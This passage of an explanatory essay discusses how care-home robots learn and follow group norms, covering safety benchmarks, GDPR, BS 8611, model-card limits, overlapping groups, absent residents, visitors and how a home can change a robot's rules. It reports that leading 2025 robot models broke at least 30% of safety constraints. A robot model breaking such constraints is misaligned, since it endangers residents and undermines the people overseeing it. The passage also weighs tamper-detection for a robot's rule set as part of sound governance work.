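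The AI models that run robots don't yet meet such standards by themselves. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the leading models of 2025 broke at least 30% of safety constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, physics and visual input together. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's 2026 model follows safety constraints better than its predecessors.

In Europe, the GDPR also restricts how a robot may record and store the residents' conversations and reactions, which provide much of its evidence about their norms. It doesn't specify whose reactions should count, and rules about reliability and safe stopping don't determine when the television should be turned off. A British standard, BS 8611, covers the ethical design of robots. But at the conference Tanqueray observed, a team of roboticists showed that the standard fitted neither their own practice nor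 users' ideas of an ethical robot.

*ARC* identifies a related gap. A model can pass a safety test even if no one has certified the whole robot or established what it may do at a particular site. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) points to work that maps the risks of such robots to gaps in regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain.

A maker's terms of use can be stricter than its tests. In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model that plans a robot's actions, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A care home that let it hand out medicine would be ignoring that instruction. It is less clear whether serving biscuits to a diabetic resident counts as safety-critical.

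### Overlapping groups, absent members and visitors

The 17 people in the home also belong to smaller groups, and some people who care about the outcome live elsewhere. Arnold and Scheutz (2017), in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, imagine a robot in the common area of a senior centre. One resident has become fond of talking to it, and her mood has improved. She has also started to bring sugary food, which her family and doctors have asked the centre to keep from her. Other residents want more time with the robot, and the staff rely on it to enforce the rules and report signs of distress. One evening she asks it to stay late and to keep secret a conversation about her health.

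Arnold and Scheutz ask on whose behalf a robot is working. It could have a standard reply naming the person it must obey on each subject, but they point out that people also give reasons, and that the robot may know something the others don't. They think it may be better for the robot to disappoint a person by explaining the limits of its confidentiality than to let them believe in a bond that can't exist.

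Malle and colleagues include the community that holds a norm in their definition of it, which helps when groups overlap. The robot could store one rule for the night shift and another for the residents, without averaging the two. The home would then decide which group's rule applies to each subject. A resident could decide about her own room, everyone about the television, and a doctor about prescriptions. Sugar is hard to assign because it concerns both a resident's food and her medical treatment.

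Membership can also change what an act means. Edelman and colleagues give the example of automated moderators that ban members of a minority for using a slur the group has reclaimed among themselves. A robot that hears two friends use such a word shouldn't scold them or start using it itself.

People who are away can't object when others break a norm. Suppose the owner of the window chair spends three weeks in hospital and others begin to sit there. The robot sees dozens of people take the chair without complaint and concludes that the norm has lapsed, but the person most likely to complain hasn't been there. The robot should keep her last known view on record until she comes back or gives up the chair.

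A resident with severe dementia may be present but unable to answer a survey. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for people whose preferences are hard to find out, such as small children. But a daughter who speaks for her mother may have wishes of her own, such as keeping her mother away from cake. The robot should therefore keep taking the mother's smiles and frowns into account, whatever her representative decides.

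Visitors can have too much influence on what a robot learns. If 15 relatives come on a Sunday, they outnumber the 12 residents, and a robot that gives everyone in the room equal weight would learn the relatives' norms. Visitors should have a say in what the robot does to them, such as whether it films their children, but not in when it switches off the television.

### When the group changes its mind

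Suppose staff and residents meet and agree on ten o'clock. If the rule were written down, somebody would only have to change one word. The robot that learned from corrections still favours nine by a trillion to one, and it would need 20 corrections in the other direction just to become undecided. At one correction an evening, the residents would miss the end of the film for almost three weeks.

If a rule is easy to change, one person can easily change it alone. Sermanet and colleagues suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the robot's constitution with one of the official version. This would detect a prankster's changes to the robot's copy, but not a change made by a manager who has access to the official version and wants the time to be nine o'clock. To prevent that, the home could require a joint meeting of residents and staff for any change, and let either group call one.

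In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield describes all normative systems as a tension between stability and adaptation. If anyone could reopen the television question every evening, the most stubborn person would eventually win. A scheduled review every few months would prevent this, but groups also change their norms without holding a meeting. If the films get longer and nobody minds, a robot that still switches the television off at ten is enforcing a rule that the group has dropped. At the next meeting, the robot could report that people had kept the television on until half past ten on 20 of the last 30 evenings without complaint, and ask whether they wanted to change the rule.
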